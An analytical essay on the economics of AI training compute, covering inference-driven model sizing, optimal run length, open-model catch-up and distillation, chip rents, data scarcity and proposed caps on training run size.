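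Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, reaches a certain error with the least possible training compute. The exponents in the Chinchilla paper's scaling law imply that a model half the size needs about 2.4 times as many training tokens to reach the same error, and a model a quarter of the size needs about 11.5 times as many. The next table gives the total compute, in units of 10^24 FLOP, for training each model and then generating different numbers of tokens over its lifetime.

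| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Total with 1 trillion tokens generated | Total with 20 trillion | Total with 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 21.2 |
| 50 billion | 4.8 trillion | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 11.4 |
| 25 billion | 23 trillion | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 |

The largest of these models is the best choice for a lab with few users, and the smallest is best for a lab that expects to generate 100 trillion tokens. The smallest takes almost three times as much compute to train as the largest, though it is no more capable. A lab that gains many customers may therefore do larger training runs even if nobody would pay more for a better model.

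This also reduces the training compute a lab saves when its recipe improves. Suppose the lab expects to generate 30 trillion tokens, can choose any model size, and wants to keep the same capability. A recipe that halves the training compute needed at every size would cut the lab's training compute by only about 37%, because the lab would now choose to train an even smaller model for longer. Energy economists would call this a rebound of about a quarter of the potential saving.

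Developers appear to train models on more text than the minimum-compute rule recommends. A comment on *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead* estimates that Kimi K2, an open Chinese model that uses about 30 billion parameters at a time, and an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 were each trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The comment suggests this might be around twice the most efficient amount for mixture-of-experts models like these. That factor is uncertain because researchers know less about the best balance between model size and training text for these models than for dense ones.

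Reasoning models and agents generate many more tokens for each task, which strengthens the incentive to train small models for longer. Cheaper inference weakens that incentive. If new software halved the cost of generating a token, a lab expecting to generate 100 trillion tokens would choose the same model size as it would have for 50 trillion at the old cost.

A lab can also avoid the choice by training a large model and distilling it into a smaller one for customers. Epoch AI mentions this as a reason to doubt that inference costs determined the size of GPT-5. Distillation also makes training compute harder to define, and Epoch AI leaves open whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one.

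## Can fast progress make it better to wait or to copy?

A lab that has just found a more efficient training method can expect to find more soon, and so can its rivals. Both could make the lab less willing to start a large training run. If methods will be three times as efficient next year, the lab may get a better model by waiting. And if rivals can soon match the finished model for a fraction of its cost, the lab has less time to earn back what it spent.

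### The best length for a run

Imagine a lab with a fixed number of chips and a fixed release date. An earlier start gives the chips more time to train the model but commits the lab to an older recipe. Let T be the length of the run in years and g the rate at which recipes improve, so that efficiency grows by a factor of e^g a year. A run that starts T years before the release misses out on a factor of e^(gT), so its effective compute is proportional to

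T × e^(−gT)

As the run gets longer, the first factor grows at a proportional rate of 1/T and the second shrinks at a rate of g. Effective compute is highest when the two rates are equal, which gives

T = 1/g

If efficiency triples every year, g is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1, and the best run lasts about 11 months. If efficiency grows tenfold every year, g is about 2.3 and the best run lasts about 5 months. The next table shows how much a lab loses by choosing a different length.

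| Length of run | Effective compute, recipes improving 3× a year | Effective compute, recipes improving 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 57% of the maximum | 88% |
| 6 months | 86% | 99% |
| 12 months | Over 99% | 63% |
| 24 months | 66% | 13% |

Efficiency gains change the best length for a training run only if they are still to come. A twofold gain that the lab already has doubles the effective compute of runs of every length, so the best length stays the same. But if the lab comes to expect tenfold yearly progress instead of threefold, its best run on the same chips becomes less than half as long, and so uses less than half as much physical compute.

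In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) extended this argument to chips as well as training recipes, since a lab that buys its chips at the start also misses later hardware improvements. With hardware progress alone, they found that a run should last at most 3.6 years. The limit fell to 1.2 years when they added the rate of algorithmic progress that Hernandez and Brown had measured in image classifiers. It fell to 6.5 months when they also included growing budgets, which give labs another reason to wait because a lab that starts later can afford more chips.

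In May 2026 they added a case in which the lab buys more chips during the run. The lab then doesn't need to wait for a larger budget, and the limit rises to 10.2 months. It still has a reason to wait for a better training recipe, because they assume the recipe stays "more or less fixed" once training begins.

Epoch AI currently estimates 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2. This assumes that recipes improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold. With the tenfold rate for recipes that Anson Ho of Epoch AI considers most likely, the same formula gives 4.6 months. Ho's range runs from 2 to 50 times a year, which gives about 12 months at the low end and 3 at the high end.

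### More chips for a shorter time

A lab can shorten a run without making it smaller by using more chips. For example, about 210,000 chips could do in just over 5 months what 100,000 chips do in 11. The lab could then start almost 6 months later and finish at the same time. If recipes improve tenfold a year, the recipe available by then would be about three times as efficient. If the lab rents chips at a constant hourly price, both runs would cost the same.

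Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't apply to a lab that rents a small part of the available capacity. Such a lab should wait as long as possible and then train briefly on a very large number of chips. A lab that owns its chips also has some freedom to train for less time on more chips. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a test of the model that students and Epoch AI researchers worked on in 2023, points out that a company can keep using its chips or rent them out after a run ends. The original calculation counts the chips' whole purchase price as a cost of one run, which makes buying more chips for a shorter run look too expensive.

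A lab can shorten a training run by using more chips, but only to a limited extent, because it needs enough chips, power and fast connections at the same time and can't divide a run among an unlimited number of chips. Epoch AI suggests that developers could respond to a limit on training time by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several clusters. If they can, faster progress in training recipes will mainly lead to shorter runs on more chips, and it won't necessarily reduce total compute.

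Labs don't appear to have planned past training runs around future progress. The 2023 test covered 95 runs, the longest of which took six months. On average, they used chips that had come out about two and a half years earlier and delivered roughly half as much computation per dollar as the best available. For runs above 10^20 FLOP, the chips were about three years old. Longer runs didn't use worse hardware, though we would expect them to if labs were trading off run length against hardware quality. Researchers connected with EleutherAI, a group that develops open models, said they couldn't plan around progress because it was too hard to predict.

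Most of these runs were tiny by current standards, and a lab spending hundreds of millions of dollars may plan more carefully. But in a reply to the test, a member of Epoch AI's staff said that large developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late. The staff member still defended an upper limit of about a year on run length, and mentioned that recent large runs, such as the one for Llama 3, often took up to 90 days. Even if recipes improved tenfold a year, the best length would be more than three months, so the prospect of better recipes probably isn't why those runs were short.

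### Changing the recipe during a run

The case for waiting also assumes that a lab can't improve a run after it starts. But developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, and a commenter on *The longest training run* notes that they can resume from such a copy with an improved learning method. Changing the data or the learning rate partway through is generally easier than changing the architecture.

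If labs can apply half of all progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, to a run already underway, the best run length rises by about 39%. That makes it 15 months if training recipes improve threefold a year and 7 months if they improve tenfold. If labs could apply every improvement to an existing run, they would have no reason to delay the start.

Shayne Longpre, a doctoral researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that much of the progress now comes after a model's release, through further reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. A lab can therefore pretrain a model this year and apply next year's post-training methods to it, which makes starting a large pretraining run now less risky. This can also make the next run less urgent, since the lab can keep improving the model it already has.

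### How soon others catch up

A lab that times its training run well can still lose money if competitors catch up too quickly. The best-documented of these competitors are the developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. The time they take to catch up is a rough guide to how long a leading lab can charge for something nobody else offers cheaply.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about 3 months behind the best closed ones on its capability index. It later estimated that the lag since January 2026 had averaged 4 months, or 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity and about 7 months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

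*How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks to measure how long open models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. The gap is 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. The most likely explanation is that some developers train on the public questions or tune their models to them. Faulty hosting of open models could account for part of the larger gap, because testers who want to keep their questions private often run these models through outside providers. The analysis also suggests that the lag is even longer in real work, where closed labs have more feedback from business customers. On both kinds of benchmark, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

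Benchmark gaps don't show whether customers would accept the cheaper model, but more of them now seem to. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, July 2026) reported that a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot rivaled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. The chief executive of Kong, a software company, told Axios that use of open models had surged because the leading models were "too expensive". *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas the newer Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow quickly. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but a model that can do a leader's most profitable work is a more serious competitor than one that only matches its benchmark scores.

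### How quickly a given capability gets cheaper

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined benchmark results with past prices to calculate the cost of reaching a given score. Between April 2024 and November 2025, this cost fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year on tests of scientific knowledge, mathematics and programming. To estimate how much of the fall came from better algorithms, they looked only at open models, whose sellers have little room for profit, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The remaining decline was about threefold a year. A September 2026 article from Epoch AI gives a faster overall decline of 13-fold a year.

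*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline in a broader price index, built from 21,024 listed prices and a capability scale based on benchmark scores. The price of a token from a model of constant quality fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, but it didn't fall at all in the last seven months of that period. The data don't establish any decline in the price of a completed task. Gundlach and colleagues' main estimate follows models that offer the best performance for the money, while Zhu covers the whole range of models on sale, including many that are poor value. The cheapest good substitute is a bigger threat to a leading lab than the typical price is.

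Zhu also found that the list prices of existing models fell only about 7% a year, though the data don't include private discounts. Nearly all the improvement came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price. Sellers evidently didn't respond to cheaper rivals by cutting list prices much. Copying may therefore hurt a lab mainly by taking away customers and forcing it to offer a better model at the old price.

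Fast progress also lets followers train with less compute. In *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, Scher compares two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. The second outperformed the first with roughly a tenth of the training compute. Because both models came from the same company, this isn't an example of one firm copying another, but it shows how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model can fall.

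### What a follower gains by copying

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether efficiency could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. In 2025, MiniMax and Z.ai together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic. A lab in their position could invent better training methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Any of these would narrow the gap only if it helped the follower more than the leader.

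According to the essay, smaller labs are unlikely to invent better recipes faster than the leaders, since they have less compute for experiments and usually pay researchers less. Copying recipes helps them, but the leaders can copy too, especially from open models whose developers publish their methods. Researchers also move between companies in both directions. A follower that learns a new method on the day of a release still needs perhaps three months for its own training run, and more time to work out the details.

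Copying through distillation has a clearer advantage. When DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series on R1's outputs, the savings in pretraining compute were severalfold on a science test and far larger on a mathematics test. The results depended heavily on the smaller model's size. R1 scored 79.8% on a difficult mathematics competition, while the distilled models scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. Based on a wider range of tests, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Distillation also needs little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough for one distillation of R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

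A distilled model tends to be worse at recalling facts, and its developer probably still needs to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning to make the model reason well in many settings. A leading lab can also keep its best model private or sell it only to selected customers, which protects its lead but gives up revenue.

These gains affect a leader's budget in different ways.

| Efficiency gain | Effect on a follower | Effect on the best model a leader can train |
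|---|---|---|
| Distilling a rival's model | Cuts the cost of catching up | None |
| Copying a rival's recipe | Cuts the cost of catching up | None, unless the leader lacked the recipe |
| A new recipe that works equally well at every size | Makes any given model cheaper | Makes it better |
| A new recipe that works best in large runs | Helps less | Makes it much better |

Even a gain that every lab shares can shorten the leader's lead, measured in time. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, both increase their compute fivefold a year, and both use the same training recipes. If recipes improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold, and the follower needs about 10 months to reach the leader's present level. If recipes improve tenfold a year, it needs about 7 months. If distillation also cut the compute the follower needs to a third, these delays would fall to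 about 5 and 4 months. These estimates are close to the measured lags, although other assumptions could produce similar numbers.

If a model's profits are proportional to the time it stays ahead, halving that time halves its value. The best budget then halves if the value curve is logarithmic, and falls to a quarter if it is a square-root curve. On the square-root curve, a twofold efficiency gain would double the budget if the model's profitable life stayed the same. If the gain also shortened that life by 30%, the budget would stay about the same.

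### Does a model repay its cost?

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) gives the most detailed public estimate, which covers the four months from GPT-5's release in August 2025 to the release of GPT-5.2 that December. OpenAI took in about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on inference, which left a gross profit of $2 billion. Salaries, marketing and administration used up nearly all of it. In the four months before GPT-5's release, the company had spent about $5 billion on R&D. At this rate, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to cover that amount from gross profit alone.

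The calculation covers all of OpenAI's products, because the company doesn't publish figures for individual models. Counting four months of R&D is also somewhat arbitrary, because some of that work will help with later models and some of the work behind GPT-5 happened earlier. Still, the estimate makes it doubtful that GPT-5 repaid its full development cost while it was OpenAI's leading model.

Amodei has argued that individual models can be profitable even when the company loses money every year. In his example, which *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes, a company spends $100 million training a model that brings in $200 million the next year. By then it is spending $1 billion on the next model, which will bring in $2 billion. Its accounts show growing losses, although each model brings in twice what it cost to train. But the $200 million is revenue, and at the gross margin of about 30%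 that Sevilla and colleagues estimate for OpenAI, it would leave only about $60 million. If the model also lost its customers after four months, it would leave about $20 million.

Neither calculation settles whether a larger training run is worthwhile, because most R&D spending goes to things other than the final run. Epoch AI's data give a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5. At 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $150 million, or about ten days of OpenAI's gross profit. Reinforcement learning often uses chips less efficiently, but even if the run cost five times as much, four months of gross profit would have more than covered it.

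OpenAI could therefore have lost money on GPT-5 as a whole and still have had reason to train a larger model. A run twice as large would have cost about $150 million more, excluding extra experiments and the higher cost of serving a larger model. A 7.5% increase in gross profit over those four months would have covered that cost. A short commercial life makes the extra spending harder to recover, but much less so than the comparison with $5 billion suggests.

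A lab can also earn substantial revenue from a model before open models catch up. GPT-5 brought in its $2 billion of gross profit in about the time open models now take to catch up on Epoch AI's index. Google, another leading lab, arguably overtook GPT-5 within three months with Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI itself replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.2. A lab that replaces its own model can keep the customers. Sevilla and colleagues add that an unprofitable model may still attract users and investors who help pay for the next one.

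### When competition makes a lab spend more

Copying by rivals reduces what a lab earns from training a new model, but it also reduces what the lab earns if it doesn't train one. Suppose a lab makes $1 billion a month from its current model while that model is ahead, and only $200 million a month once rivals have matched it. A new model would bring in $1.25 billion a month while it was ahead.

If rivals could never match either model, the new one would add $250 million a month, or $3 billion in its first year. But if they have just matched the current model, the new one adds $1.05 billion for every month it stays ahead.

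| How long the new model stays ahead | What it adds in its first year |
|---|---|
| 12 months | $12.6 billion |
| 8 months | $8.4 billion |
| 4 months | $4.2 billion |
| 2 months | $2.1 billion |

In this example, the threat of copying strengthens the lab's reason to train a new model if that model will stay ahead for at least three months, and weakens it if the lead will be shorter. Once rivals have matched the current model, the faster they can copy the next one, the less valuable it is to the lab. The measured lags of 4 to 10 months are long enough for competition to keep spending high, but better distillation would reduce the return on the next model.

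A lab that fears falling behind might improve its training methods instead of enlarging its training run. But methods spread between companies, and Epoch AI concludes in its essay on followers that compute is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. A lab that expects others to learn its methods may therefore prefer to rely on having more chips.

Buyers may also pay a larger premium for the best model when compute is expensive. Suppose two models need the same computation for a job, and the better model's developer charges $3 on top of the compute cost while the other charges $1. If the compute costs $2, the better model is 67% more expensive. If it costs $20, the difference is only 10%. A developer can also charge more if its model needs less computation. If its model needs one chip-hour and a rival's needs two, it can charge up to $2 extra when a chip-hour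 costs $2, and up to $20 extra when it costs $20.

The advantage disappears if the cheaper model is small enough to finish the job with less compute, which is common in routine work. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the leading models on benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the models were larger or reasoned for longer. According to Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, many users still pay for the most intelligent model, and the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A leading lab can most easily justify a larger run when the resulting model does work that no cheaper model can yet do, and customers adopt it for that work in the few months before others catch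 up.

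## What happens when chips, data or permitted run size are limited?

A lab may expect a larger training run to pay for itself but be unable to do it, because it can't get enough chips or good text or because the law sets a maximum size. Researchers still keep improving training methods, and how those improvements affect training budgets depends on which limit the lab faces.

### When labs compete for the same chips

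A single lab can usually rent a few more chips without affecting their price. But if a more efficient training method makes every lab want a larger run, the labs bid up the price of existing chips, because manufacturers need years to build new factories.

In one extreme case, the number of chips is fixed and only these labs use them. The price of a chip-hour then adjusts until the labs' demand matches the supply. The next table compares this case with one where chips are plentiful and their price is constant. In both cases, every lab has adopted a recipe with a gain of 2.

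| How value depends on effective compute x | Change in run size if chips are plentiful | Change in chip price if supply is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to x^0.5 | Doubles | Rises 41% |
| Logarithm of x | None | None |
| Linear in a power-law error, exponent 0.093 | Falls 6% | Falls 6% |
| A constant minus b/x | Falls 29% | Falls 50% |

With the square-root curve, each lab would like to double its run but can't, because chips are scarce. Labs instead spend 41% more on runs of the same size, and the extra money goes to the owners of the chips. The labs still get better models, since the new recipe doubles their effective compute. Training budgets can therefore rise after an efficiency gain without runs becoming physically larger.

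In practice, manufacturers increase production when prices rise, but slowly. Suppose buyers become willing to pay twice as much for any given quantity of compute, the price elasticity of demand is one, and supply grows by 0.2% for each 1% rise in price. The price then rises by 78% and the quantity by only 12%.

The supply of chips is already growing more slowly than the largest training runs have grown. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, compared with fivefold a year for frontier training compute. Both trends can continue for a while because the leading labs use only part of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share starts at 20% and grows by a third each year because their compute grows faster than the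 world's, it will reach about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

At that point they could no longer grow mainly by outbidding other users. To keep increasing its compute fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Runs could still get larger without that speedup, since even constant spending adds chips for years and newer chips provide more compute per dollar.

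### Could better models make chips more expensive?

The rent for a chip depends on what its users can earn with it. A smarter model does more valuable work on the same chip, so its developer can pay more. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in 2025, while OpenAI's compute, for which Epoch AI has better data, grew about fourfold. If a lab's revenue keeps growing tenfold a year and its compute only threefold or fourfold, its revenue per chip must roughly triple each year.

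A lab could do this by charging higher margins, but competition limits how much it can charge. It could also move chips from research to serving paying customers, but its models would then improve more slowly. If neither is enough, the remaining possibility is that compute becomes more expensive and customers pay the higher price.

As an extreme example, if one H100 could run a model that fully replaced a software engineer paid $250,000 a year, the chip would earn about $28.50 for every hour of the year. In September 2026 an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). Labs would bid up the rent until it was much closer to what the chip could earn.

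Higher rents like these would offset gains in training efficiency. If chip prices and training efficiency both triple in a year, effective compute costs the same as before. Leading labs can cope with expensive chips more easily than a newcomer, which has to pay the same rent before it has any revenue.

The case for rising prices also depends on how fast supply can grow. A rough breakdown of threefold yearly growth in compute has three factors:

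1.4 × 1.2 × 1.8 ≈ 3

Better chip technology multiplies AI compute by 1.4 a year, and new factories multiply it by another 1.2. The remaining factor of 1.8 comes from AI companies taking manufacturing capacity away from phones and other devices, which can't continue for long. AI's share of one leading manufacturing process may rise from 60% to 86% by the end of 2027. Without this shift in capacity, compute would grow only about 1.7-fold a year. More factories could make up some of the difference, but a shortage of the machines that print the finest chip patterns will probably limit construction until at least 2030.

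There are good reasons to doubt that prices will rise this far. Revenue may not keep growing tenfold a year, and ten million artificial engineers would probably be worth less on average than the first thousand. Economists generally find that skilled immigration doesn't lower wages in the long run, because new workers also create demand for each other's work, but no wave of immigration has been that large or sudden. Much valuable work also depends on slow physical steps. A model can generate a drug candidate in minutes, but doctors still need years to test it on patients.

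Forecasts of scarcity have a poor record, too. In 1980 the ecologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over the next ten years, and lost. Ehrlich would have won in some other decades, though, and mining companies can probably raise output in response to high prices more easily than chipmakers can.

### Chip rents in 2026

GPU rents rose for most of 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put the increase for the H100 at 40% around the time Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $25 billion, and attributed it to demand for Claude, open models and newly funded companies. 정, citing the trading platform Ornn, reports a September price of $3.28, up 22% from a month earlier. The H100 came out in 2022, and older chips normally get cheaper when newer ones appear, but companies that couldn't get enough newer chips were apparently renting H100s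 instead.

At 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $2.2 billion. At $3.28 per chip-hour, it would cost about $3.7 billion. A lab paying the higher rate would need a training method 1.64 times as efficient to offset the increase. Many labs pay less because they signed contracts earlier, but some may pay more because they need large, secure clusters that small sellers can't offer.

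Some chip rents then fell in November. SpaceX, which now owns xAI and rents out its data centers, cut the price of small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200s. By the end of the month, Ornn's index for one Blackwell chip, the B300, had fallen 24% from its October level, and its index for another, the B200, had fallen about 9% since early November.

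The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. In the same outlet's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, brokers say some AI startups may have rented more servers than they can use. New US rules that stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers may also free up chips for others.

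A few weeks of lower prices don't refute the argument that chips are scarce. Even after the fall, the B200 rented for $9.52 an hour on November 28, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), compared with $6.75 in early September, though the two figures may not come from the same index. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that only deployments of about 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper, while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. Musk sells both kinds of capacity, so he has an interest in saying this. If he is right, the chips that became cheaper were mostly unsuitable for the largest training runs.

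Supply may also respond faster than the rough breakdown implies. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Somala and You report that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Parekh cites a JPMorgan forecast that shipments of all AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, a 43% increase. Computing power would grow by more than that, because each generation of chips is faster.

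### What a fixed stock of text does to large runs

More chips help less if a lab runs out of text to train on. Under the Chinchilla paper's rule, the amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute, so when compute grows fivefold a year, the text needed grows about 2.2-fold.

The rule calls for about 20 tokens per parameter, so a run using D tokens should take about 0.3 × D² FLOP. The web archive of 240 trillion tokens in Mohri and colleagues' projection would support a run of 1.7 × 10^28 FLOP. If filtering left only a tenth of it, the rest would support just 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, about a third of what they estimate the largest pretraining runs already use. Labs that train small models for longer, to save on inference, need more text than the rule implies.

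Suppose a lab has already used all its text once, in a run with the best balance between model size and data. It can put further compute only into a larger model. With the exponents in the Chinchilla paper, the error above the floor falls like this:

| Compute compared with the first run | Fall in error with enough new text | Fall in error with no new text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 30% | 25% |
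| 100 times | 51% | 36% |
| 1,000 times | 65% | 41% |

The first tenfold increase in compute reduces error almost as much without new text as with it. But going from 100 to 1,000 times the original compute removes another 15% of the original error when text is plentiful and only 5% when it isn't. Without new text, enlarging the model can never remove more than 45% of the original error in total, because the rest comes from having too little text.

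A shortage of text also changes how a lab responds to a more efficient training method. If the lab's income rises linearly as error falls, doubling efficiency cuts its optimal budget by about 9% when text is plentiful. When text is fixed, a method that makes each parameter as effective as two cuts the budget by about 16%, because it reduces the only part of the error that more compute could still reduce. A method that makes each token as useful as two leaves the budget unchanged when text is fixed.

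That second kind of recipe makes additional text less valuable. If a model learns twice as much from each token, one more token removes about 18% less error than before. Larger models can make low-quality text more valuable, because a lab with more compute may want pages that it used to filter out.

### Repeated and synthetic text

The easiest response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text several times. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues tested this in about 400 training runs and found that up to about four passes over the same text worked almost as well as new text. Further passes helped less and less, and eventually not at all. Because compute needs grow with the square of the amount of text, four passes would support a run that uses about 16 times as much compute. If compute grew fivefold a year, runs would reach that size in less than two years.

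More recent work focuses on the content of training text rather than the amount. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage, where a shortage of coverage means that existing data has no examples of some skills. It judges that limited quantity and quality already somewhat reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs. There is plenty of computer code, for instance, but very little data showing how a good researcher chooses which experiment to run.

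Synthetic text can fill some of these gaps. A model can rewrite good pages in different forms, or generate long reasoning about a problem and then be trained on its best answer. But a model trained only on synthetic text often does worse than one trained on some human text as well. Reinforcement learning avoids part of the problem, because the model produces its own attempts and software checks them. Forethought thinks a shortage of good internet text held back progress in 2025, and that new techniques such as reinforcement learning made up for it.

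Improving data may get harder as models get better. Developers have mostly filtered text or paid experts for demonstrations, which captures skills that people already have. Once a model is better than the experts, someone has to create harder problems and better solutions than any that exist. Forethought expects this to slow progress without stopping it, because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

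Producing one good training example can take a long chain of reasoning, which requires a lot of inference and yields little text. A lab short of data may therefore want as many chips as before but use more of them to generate training material and fewer for the final run. The shortage need not limit its experiments, because researchers can reuse the same text in each one.

### If compute growth slows, do recipes improve more slowly?

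If larger runs and more experiments help researchers find better recipes, a shortage of compute should slow that research down. Whitfill and colleagues built a forecast on this idea. They start from time horizons, the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, and assume two relationships:

growth in time horizon = 0.454 × (growth in training compute + growth in recipe efficiency)

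growth in recipe efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth in experimental compute

Growth rates here are logarithmic, and λ ÷ β is again the percentage by which efficiency rises when research compute rises by 1%. If a lab splits its research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, both terms in the first line rise and fall with total compute, so when compute grows half as fast, time horizons also grow half as fast.

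Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending projections, reported in the press in 2025, which imply that compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. With this slowdown, their model projects that AI will complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because a larger share of the progress toward them happens after compute growth slows.

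The evidence for the first relationship, between compute and time horizon, comes from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models were trained in the same way but with different amounts of compute. Time horizon rose roughly as a power of compute over about four orders of magnitude, with some flattening at the top. If the flattening is real, a slowdown would cause longer delays. In a version of the forecast that includes the flattening, models become able to do week-long tasks seven years late instead of two.

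The second relationship is easier to dispute, because it treats compute as the only input to research. The paper also tests a version that includes human researchers, whose numbers at OpenAI have grown 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so including staff changes the result little. Neither version allows AI to do the research, which the paper acknowledges rules out recipes improving ever faster without more compute. Whether that could happen is one of the main points of disagreement.

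Events since 2025 have made it look less safe to assume that progress stays in fixed proportion to compute growth. METR's assessment of Anthropic found that its training recipes were improving much faster, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI assistance. Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI shows no matching jump in the growth of training compute. The dates, including the 2029 date that assumes no slowdown, probably now look too late.

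A weaker version of the argument still holds despite these objections. The paper's estimates for OpenAI imply that 1% more experimental compute raises efficiency by about 0.31% if the number of researchers stays the same, and by 0.95% if research labor grows at the same rate as compute. If recipes improve threefold a year when research compute grows fivefold, cutting that growth to 2.5-fold would slow improvement to about 2.4-fold a year under the first estimate and about 1.6-fold under the second. Forethought separately guesses, in its essay on data, that progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing, because some improvements work only in larger runs.

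Slower progress would also give labs less reason to wait for better training methods. If progress slowed from threefold a year to about 1.7-fold (the square root of three), the best length for a training run would rise from about 11 months to about 22. A lab that couldn't get more chips could partly compensate by training for longer on the chips it had, so its runs might keep growing for a time after it stopped getting new ones.

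### Caps on the size of a run

Governments could also limit run size directly. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. The cap would limit physical compute, but capability depends on effective compute, so models trained at the cap would still improve whenever researchers found better training methods. According to the proposal, the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. The agreement would therefore also ban much research on training methods, a step described in the proposal as "controversial and normally a bad idea".

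How long a cap on training compute keeps models below a given capability depends on how fast training methods improve for runs at the capped size. A 10^24 FLOP run has to become 100 times as efficient to match a 10^26 FLOP run that uses today's methods.

| Yearly efficiency gain at the cap | Basis for the rate | Time until a 10^24 run matches today's 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | September 2026 experiment on data and model design | 10 years |
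| 1.9× | Forethought's estimate for a fixed compute budget | 7 years |
| 3× | The proposed agreement | 4 years |
| 10× | Anson Ho's best guess, including post-training | 2 years |

Forethought argues that the threefold rate is too high for capped runs, because many past improvements helped more as runs grew. Using Gundlach and colleagues' results, it calculates that efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 along the path that compute actually took, but would have risen only 155-fold for runs that stayed at 10^18 FLOP. At that slower rate, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every 13 months instead of every 7. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, which labs can't repeat.

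A cap on run size might also keep some methods out of use, if they beat their rivals only in runs above the limit. Researchers might see from smaller tests that these methods would win in larger runs, but they would gain nothing from this while the cap lasted. Governments would then have less need to police research, because the cap would block some of the gains from it.

Forethought applies the same reasoning to plans that would let runs grow but try to hold back better training methods. The scenario *AI 2040*, for example, proposes increasing the largest runs from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing research on algorithms. If a method breaks even with its rival at 10^26 and its gain grows with exponent d = 0.2, it would be about 16 times as efficient as the rival at 10^32. Researchers would find an advantage that large hard to overlook, and a lab that adopted the method illegally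 would gain a great deal.

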